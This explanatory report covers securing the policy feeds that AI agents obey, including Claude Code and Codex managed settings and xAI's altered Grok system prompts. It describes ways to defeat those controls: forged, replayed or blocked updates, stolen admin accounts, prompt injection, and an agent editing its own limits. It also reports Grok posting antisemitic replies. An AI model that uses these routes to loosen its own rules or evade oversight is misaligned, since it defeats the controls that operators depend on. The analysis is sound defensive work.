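# Securing the sources of rules that AI agents are required to consult

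## What a policy source is and how one can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works through a task by calling tools. Tools are functions that fetch information, such as the text of an email, or change something, such as a bank balance. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop. A control program, called the harness, gives the model the task and the history so far. The model picks the next tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the history. The loop repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

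Agents differ from older automation in that nobody sets their steps in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice. An employee compares it with the purchase order and escalates if something looks odd. Conventional payment software applies fixed rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and may do something no one foresaw. In the example, it finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The vendor and the amount may both be within the permitted limits, but the company never asked for a new contract.

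Companies therefore give agents policies. A policy is a rule, in code or in ordinary language, about what an agent may, must or must not do. The model's instructions are a weak place to put a policy, though the obvious one, because models misread instructions and are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, concludes that no one can rely on the model's own plan, so something other than the model must enforce its limits.

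The model has no direct access to a bank account, however. Some other component has to carry out the call, and the check can go there. An enforcement point compares a proposed action with the policy and allows or blocks it. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the industry has converged on this design. The rules can be readable. One of AWS's examples, written in its policy language Cedar, permits the action "ProcessRefund" when the refund amount is below 500.

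Moving the check out of the model also lets people change the rules without changing the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents this as a selling point because security and compliance teams can set limits on tool use without editing the agent's code. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can also take settings from a server. The policy source is the place outside the agent where people store and change the current policy. The policy feed is the source together with the channel that delivers its updates. Anyone who can alter the source, forge its messages or hold up its updates can change what every dependent agent may do.

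Official advice is making agents more dependent on such sources. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn against checking permissions only once, when the system starts, because an attacker can then exploit a stale "allow" decision. They recommend consulting central policy decision points for each action. That seems right, but it makes securing the source more important, because the system will apply a corrupted policy to everything it does.

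### The path a rule travels

Take an imaginary company with 200 purchasing agents. Each agent may pay suppliers on an approved list, up to $500 per payment, and reads both the list and the limit from one policy feed. The figure of $500 passes through five places before it affects a payment:

1. An author, here the head of purchasing, writes or edits the rule.
2. A store holds the current version and, with luck, the earlier ones.
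3. A delivery channel carries the rule to the machines on which the agents run.
4. Each machine keeps a local copy, which saves fetching the rule afresh for every payment.
5. An enforcement point compares each proposed payment with the local copy and lets it through or blocks it.

The *Bundles* documentation for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, describes the same path in a real product. The author's rules go into a compressed file, called a bundle, on a web server. Each running copy of the engine polls the server for a new bundle, every 10 to 20 seconds in the sample configuration, and applies it without a restart. Since the copies poll separately, some of the 200 agents would follow the new limit slightly before the others.

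Hashes and digital signatures protect the file in transit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. To create a digital signature, the author signs an exact message with a private key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. In Open Policy Agent, the signature covers a list of the bundle's files with a hash for each. The engine verifies the signature against a public key that the operator installed by a separate route, confirms that the list matches the files present, and recomputes every hash. If any step fails, it keeps the old bundle and reports an error. Verification is optional, and if the operator has not configured it and the bundle carries no signature, the engine activates the bundle unchecked.

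A valid signature proves less than one might hope. Open Policy Agent's documentation notes that verification makes no use of the time of signing. A bundle from last spring, with last spring's supplier list, would pass each of the documented signature checks so long as the key had stayed the same, because the signature is perfectly genuine. To serve such a file on purpose is replay of an old version. (The software-update literature calls it a rollback attack, an unhelpful name, since rollback is also the word for a legitimate repair.)

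An enforcement point that cannot fetch or read its policy can fail open, which means carrying on without it, or fail closed, which means stopping. The prototype that Joshi and colleagues built fails closed, denying the request after an exception, a timeout or a missing rule. Open Policy Agent, with its disk copy switched on, can instead start from the most recently activated bundle when the server is out of reach. A network fault then need not halt purchasing, but an attacker who can only block messages can keep the agents on an outdated policy. If the company removes a fraudulent supplier from the list and the attacker blocks the update, the agents will continue to pay that supplier.

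### Integrity, update authority and rollback

A feed can be sound in two respects and fail in a third, so it helps to put three questions to it separately.

Integrity is one of the classic aims of information security, alongside confidentiality and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the idea to AI models, where it means freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. For a policy feed, it means that the policy in force at the enforcement point is exactly the one its legitimate authors issued. Suppose that only the head of purchasing can edit the rule, a second manager must approve each edit, and the store keeps every version. But the bundles travel unsigned over an unprotected connection, and an intruder changes $500 to $50,000 on the way to thirty of the machines. Anyone who checks the store still sees $500, and restoring an earlier version there would not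 help because the stored rule was never altered.

Update authority is the power to change the policy and the procedure for using that power. Suppose the company signs and checks every bundle and keeps every old version, but any of forty people in the department can save a change to the supplier list, which the server then signs automatically. If a clerk adds a relative's firm, all 200 enforcement points will correctly verify the signature. One $500 payment from each agent would then give the firm $100,000 without the clerk changing the limit.

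Rollback is the deliberate return to an earlier, good version of a rule after a bad change. This time the right person makes the change by the right procedure, and the signed rule arrives intact, but the edit replaces the list of approved suppliers with an abandoned draft. The store keeps no earlier versions, so staff have to rebuild the list from old emails while the agents work from the draft. Even a quick rollback restores only the rule, and the company must separately recover any payments made under the draft. Rollback also conflicts with the defence against replay, because an engine that rejects every older version will reject the good one too, unless its authors publish it again as the newest version.

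Mistakes of this kind can be hard to see. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders above 200 units. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked, even though it is longer and looks stricter. AWS's analysis tool compares the two versions and labels the new one "More permissive", which helps a reviewer, but the tool cannot determine whether anyone wanted the rule loosened.

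### Who might attack

An outsider starts with no rights in the company, so they have to forge a rule, change it in transit, replay an old one, block a new one, or steal a key. The Australian Signals Directorate lists altering, replaying and spoofing messages between an agent system's components among the risks. Some agents take their operating instructions from a vendor's web page or a public document, in which case the outsider only has to edit that page or document.

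An insider with edit rights can change a policy source without breaking in. Srivastava (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, describes building an agent that handled technical emergencies by following instructions on an internal wiki and could delete and recreate parts of the company's infrastructure. The security team asked what would happen if someone modified the page. Srivastava argues that trusting a source does not mean accepting every later version of it, and that most such systems do not check whether the content has changed or who changed it.

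Srivastava also ran a small test with 60 legitimate runs and 40 in which someone had altered the instructions to cause harm. A filter that looked for malicious content caught 14 of the 40 and blocked 2 legitimate runs. Checks on the integrity of the source caught 37 and blocked 4 legitimate runs. It is believable that the integrity checks caught more, since a harmful instruction such as "delete and recreate the stack" is also a normal line in a repair manual and is hard for a filter to recognize. The three misses are odd, though, because they involved changed thresholds and conditions, and a comparison of hashes would catch any changed character. The checks in the test were presumably looser than the hash comparison that Srivastava goes on to recommend.

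The supplier of the feed may be the attacker, or an attacker may have taken over the supplier. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies this case. It starts from SAGA, a system in which a central Provider stores and enforces each owner's rules on who may contact the owner's agents. A compromised Provider can return decisions that violate the rules, omit updates, or answer with stale data. It may silently discard an owner's request to revoke a rogue agent.

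Protecting against such a Provider reduces the traffic the system can handle. When Laws and colleagues spread the Provider's work over several replicas and required a quorum to agree on each operation, the system handled about 1% of its former traffic for the most common class of requests. Watching the Provider's logs kept roughly 95%, and sending it test queries kept roughly 85%, but those methods detect misconduct, which may already have done some damage.

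The governed agent could also tamper with the policy itself. If it can write to the disk that holds its local copy, it could raise its own limit, either because injected text leads it to or because the limit prevents it from finishing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges, and OpenAI includes tampering with controls among the failures to test for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes starting each task by comparing a hash of the agent's running definition with the recorded one. This would expose an agent that had rewritten itself, but it would expose an altered supplier list only if the list were part of that definition.

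### The policy that researchers take for granted

Papers on enforcing agents' rules at runtime commonly focus on the last stage of the path and assume that the policy reaching it is good. In Sapien, for example, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, one language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and a separate enforcer checks every tool call. Even if an attacker takes complete control of the agent, the policies rule out 93 to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and 62 to 85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

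Those figures depend on what Tiffany and colleagues call the policy integrity "invariant", which is that the policy reflects what the user intended. They write that a policy under an adversary's control "is equivalent to no policy at all". To protect the invariant, they keep emails, web pages and other untrusted material away from the model that writes the policy. But they assume that the request really comes from the user, that the policy-writing model is uncompromised, and that the tools behave as their documentation describes. The policy-writing model reads that documentation, so whoever writes it influences the policy.

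Other threat models have similar limits. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the policy faithfully represents the user's intentions, and excludes policies that would authorise changes to the policy itself. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) assumes that the policy engine, the signing keys and the connection between components can be trusted. Its system stopped every attack in two benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent, but the paper states that the system's review tools cannot make up for a wrongly trusted source or an over-permissive policy. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers hostile "runtime suppliers", meaning people who plant web pages or tools for agents to pick up. It excludes attackers who compromise the hosting infrastructure or the system prompt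 (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model).

Four papers are a small sample, and the assumption is fair, because anyone who wants to prove something about enforcement has to take the rule as given. But the success rates stop applying once an attacker reaches the feed. Even a flawless enforcement point would pay the clerk's relative every time. Laws and colleagues are the exception, and they worked with attacks they carried out themselves on a research system. For losses caused by real attackers who targeted the data and votes that software obeys, one has to look at finance on blockchains.

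### Blockchains in brief

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and only add to. Users authorise their entries, called transactions, with digital signatures. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021) surveys the lending, trading and investment services built on such ledgers, known as decentralized finance. These services run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. When a transaction calls a smart contract, the network's computers run its code and record the result. A transaction either succeeds completely or has no effect.

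Smart contracts cannot access outside facts directly, so a service called an oracle supplies them, for example the dollar price of a currency. The contract acts on the figure without being able to verify it, much as an enforcement point acts on the limit in its local copy.

The rules of a service also change. Many services issue governance tokens, which can be bought and sold and carry votes. The holders form a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), and their votes control its rules and funds. Proposals are executable code, so a successful vote can change the program directly. Other services leave such changes to a small council with a multisig, an account whose transactions require signatures from a set number of its key holders, for example 2 of 5. A timelock enforces a delay between the approval of a change and its taking effect, so that others can notice and react.

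A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower takes and repays the money within one transaction, and if the repayment fails, the whole transaction is undone. Someone with little money can therefore briefly control an enormous sum. Werner and colleagues point out that where a service allows a proposal, a vote and its execution inside a single transaction, an attacker can borrow enough to win the vote, pass a malicious rule and empty the funds before anyone else can respond. A timelock prevents this, but they add that it often leaves an incentive to attack more slowly.

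### What the comparison can bear

These incidents are useful because the software acts on its inputs without a person in between, as agents increasingly do. The records are also public, so outsiders can reconstruct an attack, whereas a company whose purchasing agents had overpaid would have little reason to publish the details. The sums are large enough to attract capable attackers. Werner and colleagues report that the value held in these services grew from about $700 million at the start of 2020 to over $150 billion in April 2022. In October 2020, an attacker drained $33.8 million from one of them, Harvest, by repeating the same price manipulation 32 times.

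Let *G* be the true facts outside the blockchain and *Ĝ* the version on the blockchain, such as the price an oracle reports. According to Werner and colleagues, a service works as intended only if each of its intended properties comes out the same from *Ĝ* as it would from *G*. Apart from faulty code, failures come from a gap between the two, which may be accidental or created by an attacker. In November 2020, a stray price on the exchange Coinbase set off forced sales of borrowers' collateral on the lending service Compound. The same condition describes the integrity of a policy feed if *G* is the rule as issued and *Ĝ* is the rule at the enforcement point.

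Unlike a rule, a price exists independently of whoever reports it. If an oracle's figure is far from the figure on every large exchange, something is probably wrong, though the check is imperfect because an attacker can also push a real market, as happened at Mango Markets. A spending limit has no such outside reference. A limit of $5,000 is as well formed as one of $500, and a name on a supplier list is neither true nor false, so often the only test is who issued the rule. Many rules are also plain text, where even deciding which of two versions is stricter takes judgement. AWS can automate that comparison because its policy language, Cedar, is deliberately restricted. A common remedy for bad oracles is to consult several independent sources and take the middle value, but this does not work for rules, because true copies of a rule all trace back to the same author and so are not independent.

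Multisigs, votes and timelocks should carry over better, because they control who may change something and how quickly, which matters in much the same way to a lending service and a purchasing department. Blockchain transfers are usually final, so it is worth waiting a long time before a new rule takes effect. A company can sometimes recall a payment, so it may gain less from waiting, and a two-day timelock that gave it time to catch a bad supplier list would also make it wait two days to correct one.

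## How Claude Code and Codex receive rules from a server

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents that write software. They edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, with much of the developer's access. Both companies let an employer set limits from a central server, such as which commands need a person's approval. An administrator writes the rules on a web page, and the AI company's server stores them. The agent program on each employee's computer fetches the rules from that server, keeps a copy and enforces them.

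### Claude Code's server-managed settings

Anthropic offers server-managed settings on its Team and Enterprise plans. Only Owners and Primary Owners can view or edit them. An Owner types the configuration into a web console and saves it. The editor checks the text against a published description of valid settings. If it finds an error, the button's label changes to "Update with errors", but the Owner can still save. Anthropic mentions no second approver or waiting period, so one Owner can apparently change the rules for the whole organisation.

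Besides prohibitions, the configuration can set environment variables (named values that programs read as they start) and define hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as an audit script after every file edit). The channel that delivers the rules can therefore also run programs on every developer's machine.

Claude Code requests the settings each time it starts and once an hour while a session is open. It saves a copy on the machine after each successful fetch. At the next start, it applies most of that copy immediately and fetches a fresh one in the background, so users don't have to wait for the network. If the fetch fails, Claude Code keeps using the saved copy, and Anthropic gives no general expiry time for it.

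A new machine has no saved copy of the settings. If the developer signs in as the program starts, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings to arrive. Otherwise, or if that time runs out, it opens the session without them, and the organisation's restrictions briefly do not apply. If the fetch fails, the session continues with a warning that no remote policy is in force.

Organisations that find this too lax can turn on forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which makes Claude Code fetch fresh settings before it opens a session and exit if it cannot. Claude Code saves this setting with the others, so it also applies to later starts. A new machine will not have received it yet, but Anthropic points out that a company can also install it through device-management software, which configures employees' computers remotely. The setting applies only at startup. If an hourly refresh fails, a session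 that is already running continues under the rules it has. Anthropic can also require sessions on some Team and Enterprise logins to have either the organisation's settings or a recent copy of them.

Device-management software or a file in a protected system folder can also deliver a complete policy. Anthropic ranks the server's settings above both, and all three above almost anything the developer sets. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain, without a warning. If a company has a strict profile on every laptop and an Owner then sets one harmless preference in the web console, most of the strict profile stops applying. Claude Code still reads certain settings, such as bans on particular outside tools, from every administrator's source, and an option called "merge" combines the sources more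 generally.

### Why Claude Code holds back some saved values

If Claude Code applied every setting in its saved copy at startup, a bad setting could prevent its own correction. Suppose a configuration routes each machine's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server, that an attacker runs. An Owner deletes the entry, but the next time Claude Code starts, it reads the saved copy, which still contains the entry. Claude Code would then request new settings through the attacker's proxy, and the attacker could block the correction. If the saved copy also made the machine trust the attacker's certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity, the attacker could answer in Anthropic's place and confirm the bad values.

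To keep the saved copy from affecting the fetch that confirms it, Anthropic withholds its proxy and certificate settings, server addresses and login credentials until the server confirms the settings for that session. It withholds credentials because each session receives the settings of whichever organisation owns its login, so a planted login could bring in another organisation's rules. Similarly, a saved list of plugins cannot switch off a built-in guard until the server confirms the list.

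This makes setup harder for companies whose networks require a proxy, because the machine needs the proxy's address to reach the server and the company has to supply it some other way. But the precaution seems right for any policy feed, because a policy should not control the channel that delivers its corrections. If the purchasing agents took their policy server's address from the last saved policy, one bad update could cut them off from every later one.

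### Asking the user first

Some delivered settings also need the developer's consent. These include hooks, other settings that run commands, proxy addresses, and changes that weaken the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows a dialog explaining what the organisation wants to configure, and exits if the developer refuses. Anthropic says it requires consent because such settings could pose security risks. Without this consent, whoever controls the web console could use them to run code on an employee's laptop or read its traffic.

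Whether the dialog appears can depend on the value the server delivers. A value that turns off telemetry (the reporting of usage data) applies without approval, but one that would leave it on needs approval.

This consent probably protects developers very little. A developer who refuses cannot work, and most will assume that the request really comes from their employer. Permission rules are not on Anthropic's list, so a new rule that lets Claude run more commands would presumably arrive without a dialog. Written instructions to the model no longer need approval. Anthropic reasons that they are text for Claude, not commands that Claude Code runs, and that the program still checks permissions for any tool Claude uses while following them. This reasoning holds as long as the permissions are sound, but the same Owner account controls both the permissions and the instructions.

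The dialog does not protect unattended agents. When Claude Code cannot show the dialog, it applies the delivered settings for that run only, without saving them or recording them as approved. If the 200 purchasing agents worked this way, a hook sent from a stolen Owner account would run on each agent the next time that agent started.

### Codex's cloud-managed requirements

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Administrators on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans can write requirements on a web page. Education customers have also been able to do this since June 2026, according to *Codex CLI v0.137.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026). Access to the page comes with the permission to administer Codex. That permission also covers usage analytics and managing cloud environments, so someone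 who receives it to read usage figures also gains access to the rules.

Codex can apply different requirements to different groups of users. If a user belongs to several groups, the first matching rule applies and Codex ignores the others, even on matters that the matching rule leaves open. In OpenAI's example, the first rule confines commands to a read-only sandbox and a later one restricts when Codex may act without approval. A user who matches both gets only the sandbox restriction. The order of the list is thus part of the policy, and an administrator who moves a group up or down can loosen somebody's rules without editing any of them. (In November 2026, Anthropic's own pages disagreed on whether Claude Code's server could do this. One described per-group settings as unsupported, and a slightly later one offered them on Enterprise plans.)

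OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex. In a version from about March 2026, Codex saves the rules in a signed local file after fetching them successfully. The file also contains the time it was written, an expiry time 30 minutes later, and identifiers for the user and the account. While running, Codex renews the file every five minutes. At the next start, it uses the file without contacting the server if the signature is valid, the expiry time has not passed, and the identifiers match the person signed in. Otherwise, it tries to fetch the rules from the server up to five times within 15 seconds.

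Groups have different rules, so without the identity check a developer under strict rules could use the validly signed file of a colleague under lenient ones. The expiry time limits how long an old file can be useful. The Update Framework, a design for software updates, also relies on expiry to defend against replay of old versions. However, the saved file can delay rule changes. OpenAI tells administrators that changes apply "immediately" once saved, but a developer who restarts Codex within the half hour may begin under the old rules, and an open session may keep them for longer. *Add cloud-managed config layer support*, by the OpenAI developer joeflorencio-openai (2026), describes a closely related feature as working from snapshots, with no reloading while the program runs.

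Codex's signature proves less than one that a rule's author makes with a private key. After downloading the file, Codex signs it with a secret built into the program. The signature is evidence that a copy of Codex wrote the file, but it does not prove that the employer issued the rules in it. OpenAI (2026) states in the commit history, the record of changes to the code, that the signature is meant to prevent "unsophisticated tampering" and that determined circumvention is outside the threat model.

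### Delivered rules that can only restrict

Requirements can include rules for commands that begin in a given way, such as those that delete files. Each delivered rule must use the decision "prompt", which makes Codex ask for approval, or "forbidden". Rule files on the developer's own machine may also use "allow". The Codex developer who added delivered rules in January 2026 explained in the commit history that it made no sense to require that a command always be allowed. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the most restrictive decision, so a delivered rule can never permit a command that a local rule blocks.

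This limits what a thief can do with an administrator's account. The thief could stop work by forbidding every command, but could not use these rules to approve a command. The thief could also delete the company's restrictions, and developers could then run whatever their own files permit.

Other parts of the requirements file can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. Administrators can list the network addresses that sandboxed commands may contact. They can also rewrite part of the policy for an automatic reviewer, which can decide on approvals in the user's place. OpenAI's sample text for that policy includes a list of trusted destinations, and someone who added their own server to it would weaken the rules without writing "allow". Because the reviewer can decide for the user, a "prompt" rule does not guarantee that a person sees the request. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*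 (2026) records that version 0.167.0, from November, documented a "prompt-user" rule that requires fresh approval from a human.

Hooks are another exception, and the two companies made opposite choices about them. Codex makes users review each hook that they or a plugin have installed, and stores its hash so that a changed hook needs a new review. It does not require this review for administrators' hooks, which are the ones Anthropic's dialog covers. However, Codex does not distribute the scripts that administrators' hooks run. The administrator's company has to install those separately, which may make a stolen administrator account less useful.

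A restrict-only feed for the purchasing agents could lower the $500 limit or remove a supplier from the list, but could not raise the limit or add a supplier. It would have stopped the clerk from adding a relative's firm. But companies often add suppliers, so they would need a second, slower route for additions, which would itself need protecting. Separating the two is probably still worthwhile, because removals are urgent and additions can usually wait a day.

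### Does Codex start without its rules?

OpenAI's public accounts of what Codex does in an outage contradict each other. According to the June 2026 version of *Managed configuration*, Codex applies requirements on a "best-effort" basis. If the fetch fails and Codex has no valid saved file, it continues without them.

The commit history suggests the opposite. When OpenAI's developers introduced the feature on January 30, 2026, it failed open, and they listed failing closed as work still to do. They made the command-line tool fail closed on February 27 and noted that they would later do the same for the app-server, the component through which other programs use Codex. According to the opening comment in OpenAI's source code from about March, fetching fails closed for Business and Enterprise accounts, and the code beneath it does return an error after the last failed attempt. On March 13, OpenAI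 (2026) made the app-server report failures to load the requirements when a conversation starts or resumes, which suggests that the app-server also failed closed by then.

The manual mentions a signed local file, which the developers added on February 11, but not the change of February 27. It describes the program as it stood in the 16 days between, most likely because nobody updated the paragraph.

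Codex therefore most likely fails closed today. However, OpenAI reworked how it delivers cloud configuration around the end of May, after the date of that source code, and could have changed the behaviour then. The release notes from late October to November 18 mention no such change. An administrator who depends on this behaviour should test it by starting the current version on a machine that has no saved file and no route to the server.

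### Three attacks

An outsider on the network has to pose as the maker's server to forge rules. Neither company describes a signature that the server attaches to the rules and the client verifies, so apparently only the encrypted connection prevents forgery. Blocking the rules is easier than forging them. If an outsider cuts Claude Code off from its server, by default it keeps using its last copy, which may be out of date. Codex's file expires after half an hour. If Codex then fails closed, it stops working, but if the manual is right after all, it runs without the rules.

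This attack is less attractive against Claude Code because the sessions that fetch these settings connect directly to the address that also serves the model. An outsider who blocks that address leaves the agent unable to do much. To avoid this, the outsider would have to block the settings requests while letting the model's traffic through, and encryption makes the two hard to tell apart.

A stolen administrator account is more dangerous because both feeds would treat its rules as legitimate. New rules for Claude Code reach new sessions as they start and open sessions within about an hour, apart from settings that need approval or a restart. Neither company describes a delay during which a colleague could object. Stricter rules on the laptops would not necessarily help, because both products give the server priority over them. Codex combines requirements from the server, device management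 and a local system file field by field, using the server's value wherever there is one and the other sources to fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company uses all three for its own staff. This helps where the server sets no value, but not against a thief who fills in the server's fields with permissive values. Claude Code's "merge" option protects better against such a thief, at least for settings that act as locks, because it applies the strictest value from any source.

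If an employee edits the local copy of the rules, Claude Code overwrites it at the next successful fetch. Codex rejects a casually edited file because the signature no longer matches. Neither measure stops a determined person, because the program that checks the rules runs on that person's own computer. Anthropic calls its feed "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass it without administrator rights. It recommends device management for stronger enforcement. A developer with administrator rights can still edit the managed policy, so the management software can reinstall it on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't affect a developer who calls the same model from another tool.

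The agent could also edit the file, unless the sandbox prevents it. The safest place for the purchasing agents' $500 limit is the payment service, where neither an employee nor an agent can reach it. A local check still helps catch mistakes early.

### Fail open or fail closed?

The argument for failing open is that if every client needed fresh rules to start, a fault at Anthropic or OpenAI would stop work at every customer, and a misconfigured firewall would stop work in the office behind it. Anthropic warns that with its strict setting on, users who cannot reach its server cannot start Claude Code. It exempts the login commands, because otherwise a developer whose login had expired could never renew it. The strict setting is also hard to undo on a machine that cannot reach the server, because the machine will not receive the change when an Owner turns the setting off. The company may need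 to repair such machines one by one.

However, an attacker who can cause an outage can choose when a system that fails open loses its rules. Failing closed may also be less disruptive than it seems, because if the settings and the model come from the same address, most outages that block the settings would have stopped the agent anyway.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of the 200 purchasing agents makes ten payments in an eight-hour day, and the policy server is down for four hours.

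- If the agents stop, about 1,000 payments wait. At an average cost of $2 each in staff time and late fees, the outage costs $2,000.
- If they continue under their saved rules, most payments are fine. But a fraudulent supplier that the company removed after the last fetch is still on their list, and one $500 payment from each agent would give it $100,000.
- If they continue with no rules at all, they have neither a supplier list nor a limit, and a single forged invoice could cost any amount.

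The third option is hard to defend unless another check would catch the agents' mistakes. Of the other two, stopping is cheaper if the chance of such a fraud during the outage is above 2%. That chance is surely far lower in an ordinary fault, but fraud is close to certain if someone caused the outage to keep a supplier on the list. The agents cannot tell the two kinds of outage apart, so the choice depends largely on how easily an attacker could cause one.

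A saved copy that expires is a reasonable compromise, and the March version of Codex had one. The company sets the lifetime according to how long it can tolerate an outdated rule. A thirty-minute lifetime would cover a brief fault and limit the fraudulent supplier to whatever it could collect in that time. The company could also let agents that lose contact with the server keep reading invoices but have them hold all payments, or only those to recently added suppliers.

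Anthropic makes similar distinctions when Claude Code receives its settings but cannot read one of them. If the unreadable setting imposes a restriction, Claude Code generally applies the restriction. If a list of forbidden actions is unreadable, Claude Code also withholds the permissions alongside it, so that they never apply without their restrictions. But Anthropic made exceptions where strictness would do more harm. For instance, Claude Code ignores an unreadable minimum version number. It also ignores an unreadable value for the option that stops a session when the sandbox is unavailable, because otherwise one typo could keep every session in the company from starting.

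### Logs and earlier versions

Customers can get a record of changes to Claude Code's server-managed settings through a compliance interface or an exported audit log. According to Anthropic, each entry includes the type of action, the account and device used, and references to the previous and new values. Customers can therefore find out who changed a rule and probably what it was before. OpenAI offers an interface for exporting Codex activity and audit metadata, but does not specify in its description whether the export includes the old and new text of a requirement.

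Neither company describes a button that restores an earlier version. An administrator has to find the old text and save it as a new change, which takes as long as any other change to reach each machine. In Claude Code, some corrections, including a change of model or the removal of an environment variable, take effect only after each developer restarts the program. Clearing the configuration is no quicker, because each machine keeps its saved copy until its next successful fetch.

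Companies can make this easier by keeping the master copy of the policy in their own version-control system, which stores every past version and its author. OpenAI recommends putting the configuration that companies send through device management under change control, and the same practice would work for rules typed into a web page. Anthropic advises trying a new configuration on a test machine before sending it to everyone. In Codex, a company could also assign the new rules to a small group first. These trials matter because a faulty policy that reaches every machine at once can cause an outage, as one did at Google Cloud.

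After a correction, administrators also need to know which machines have received it. Anthropic suggests asking a user to restart Claude Code and look at the result, or to run a diagnostic command on that machine. That is practical for a few developers, but a company with 200 unattended agents would have to build its own way to collect the results.

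## Grok's altered system prompt and instruction files planted for coding agents

A program checks most of the settings that Claude Code and Codex fetch from a server. Many AI systems also follow rules written in ordinary prose, which the model itself interprets. Often no separate mechanism enforces these rules, so anyone who can edit the text can change what the system does. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, internal changes altered the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. In 2026, outsiders planted files of instructions for coding agents to follow.

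An operator's software puts the system prompt before the user's first message in each conversation. The prompt typically sets the model's role and tone, the sources it should prefer and the subjects it should avoid. Because the model receives the prompt again with every request, an edit on the operator's server can affect every user from the next reply onward, without retraining the model or updating users' apps.

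When users on the social network X tag Grok in a post, it replies publicly without a person approving the reply first. Grok's system prompt is therefore a policy source, much like the purchasing agents' supplier list, though a bad version mostly harms xAI's reputation rather than its finances.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning, which included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, told users that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed it. So xAI had some kind of review, but the employee's change passed it without anyone else knowingly approving the new rule.

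xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. How long it had been live by then is unclear, though Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the episode as brief. Babuschkin treated it as a success for openness, because users had been able to see the prompt. That was generous. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a precaution against the text turning up in replies by accident. xAI was not yet publishing the prompt, so users had to coax it out of the chatbot.

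The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match received replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. Whoever made it had circumvented the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not identify the person or explain how they had done it, but a review that one person can skip does not reliably prevent unauthorized edits.

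The irrelevant replies continued for several hours before xAI restored the previous version of the prompt. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the edit, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. xAI had not clarified the connection when the article was published.

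In the third case, xAI deployed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model answers. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of outdated instructions; nobody appears to have edited the prompt directly. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

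This resembles a replay of an old version, except that no attacker was involved. The instructions were presumably xAI's own, so checking who wrote them would not have caught the problem. That would have required a check for outdated instructions, such as the expiry time in Codex's saved file.

The July change was also the hardest to undo. In February and May xAI knew which text was wrong and could restore the earlier version. In July its engineers first had to find the cause through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. They blamed three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid to offend, another to match the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two sound harmless, and a reviewer might well have approved them. But Grok reads the thread it is replying to, so matching the tone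 of a thread full of hate speech meant joining in. AWS can compare Cedar policies automatically, but there is no equivalent check for a sentence like "keep it engaging".

xAI removed the outdated code and restructured the system around it. Even so, some of the damage outlasted the bad rule. People had written so much about the episode that when users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this in mid-July, along with a second problem. When users asked Grok 4 for an opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI adjusted the prompt to deal with both.

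### What became of xAI's remedies

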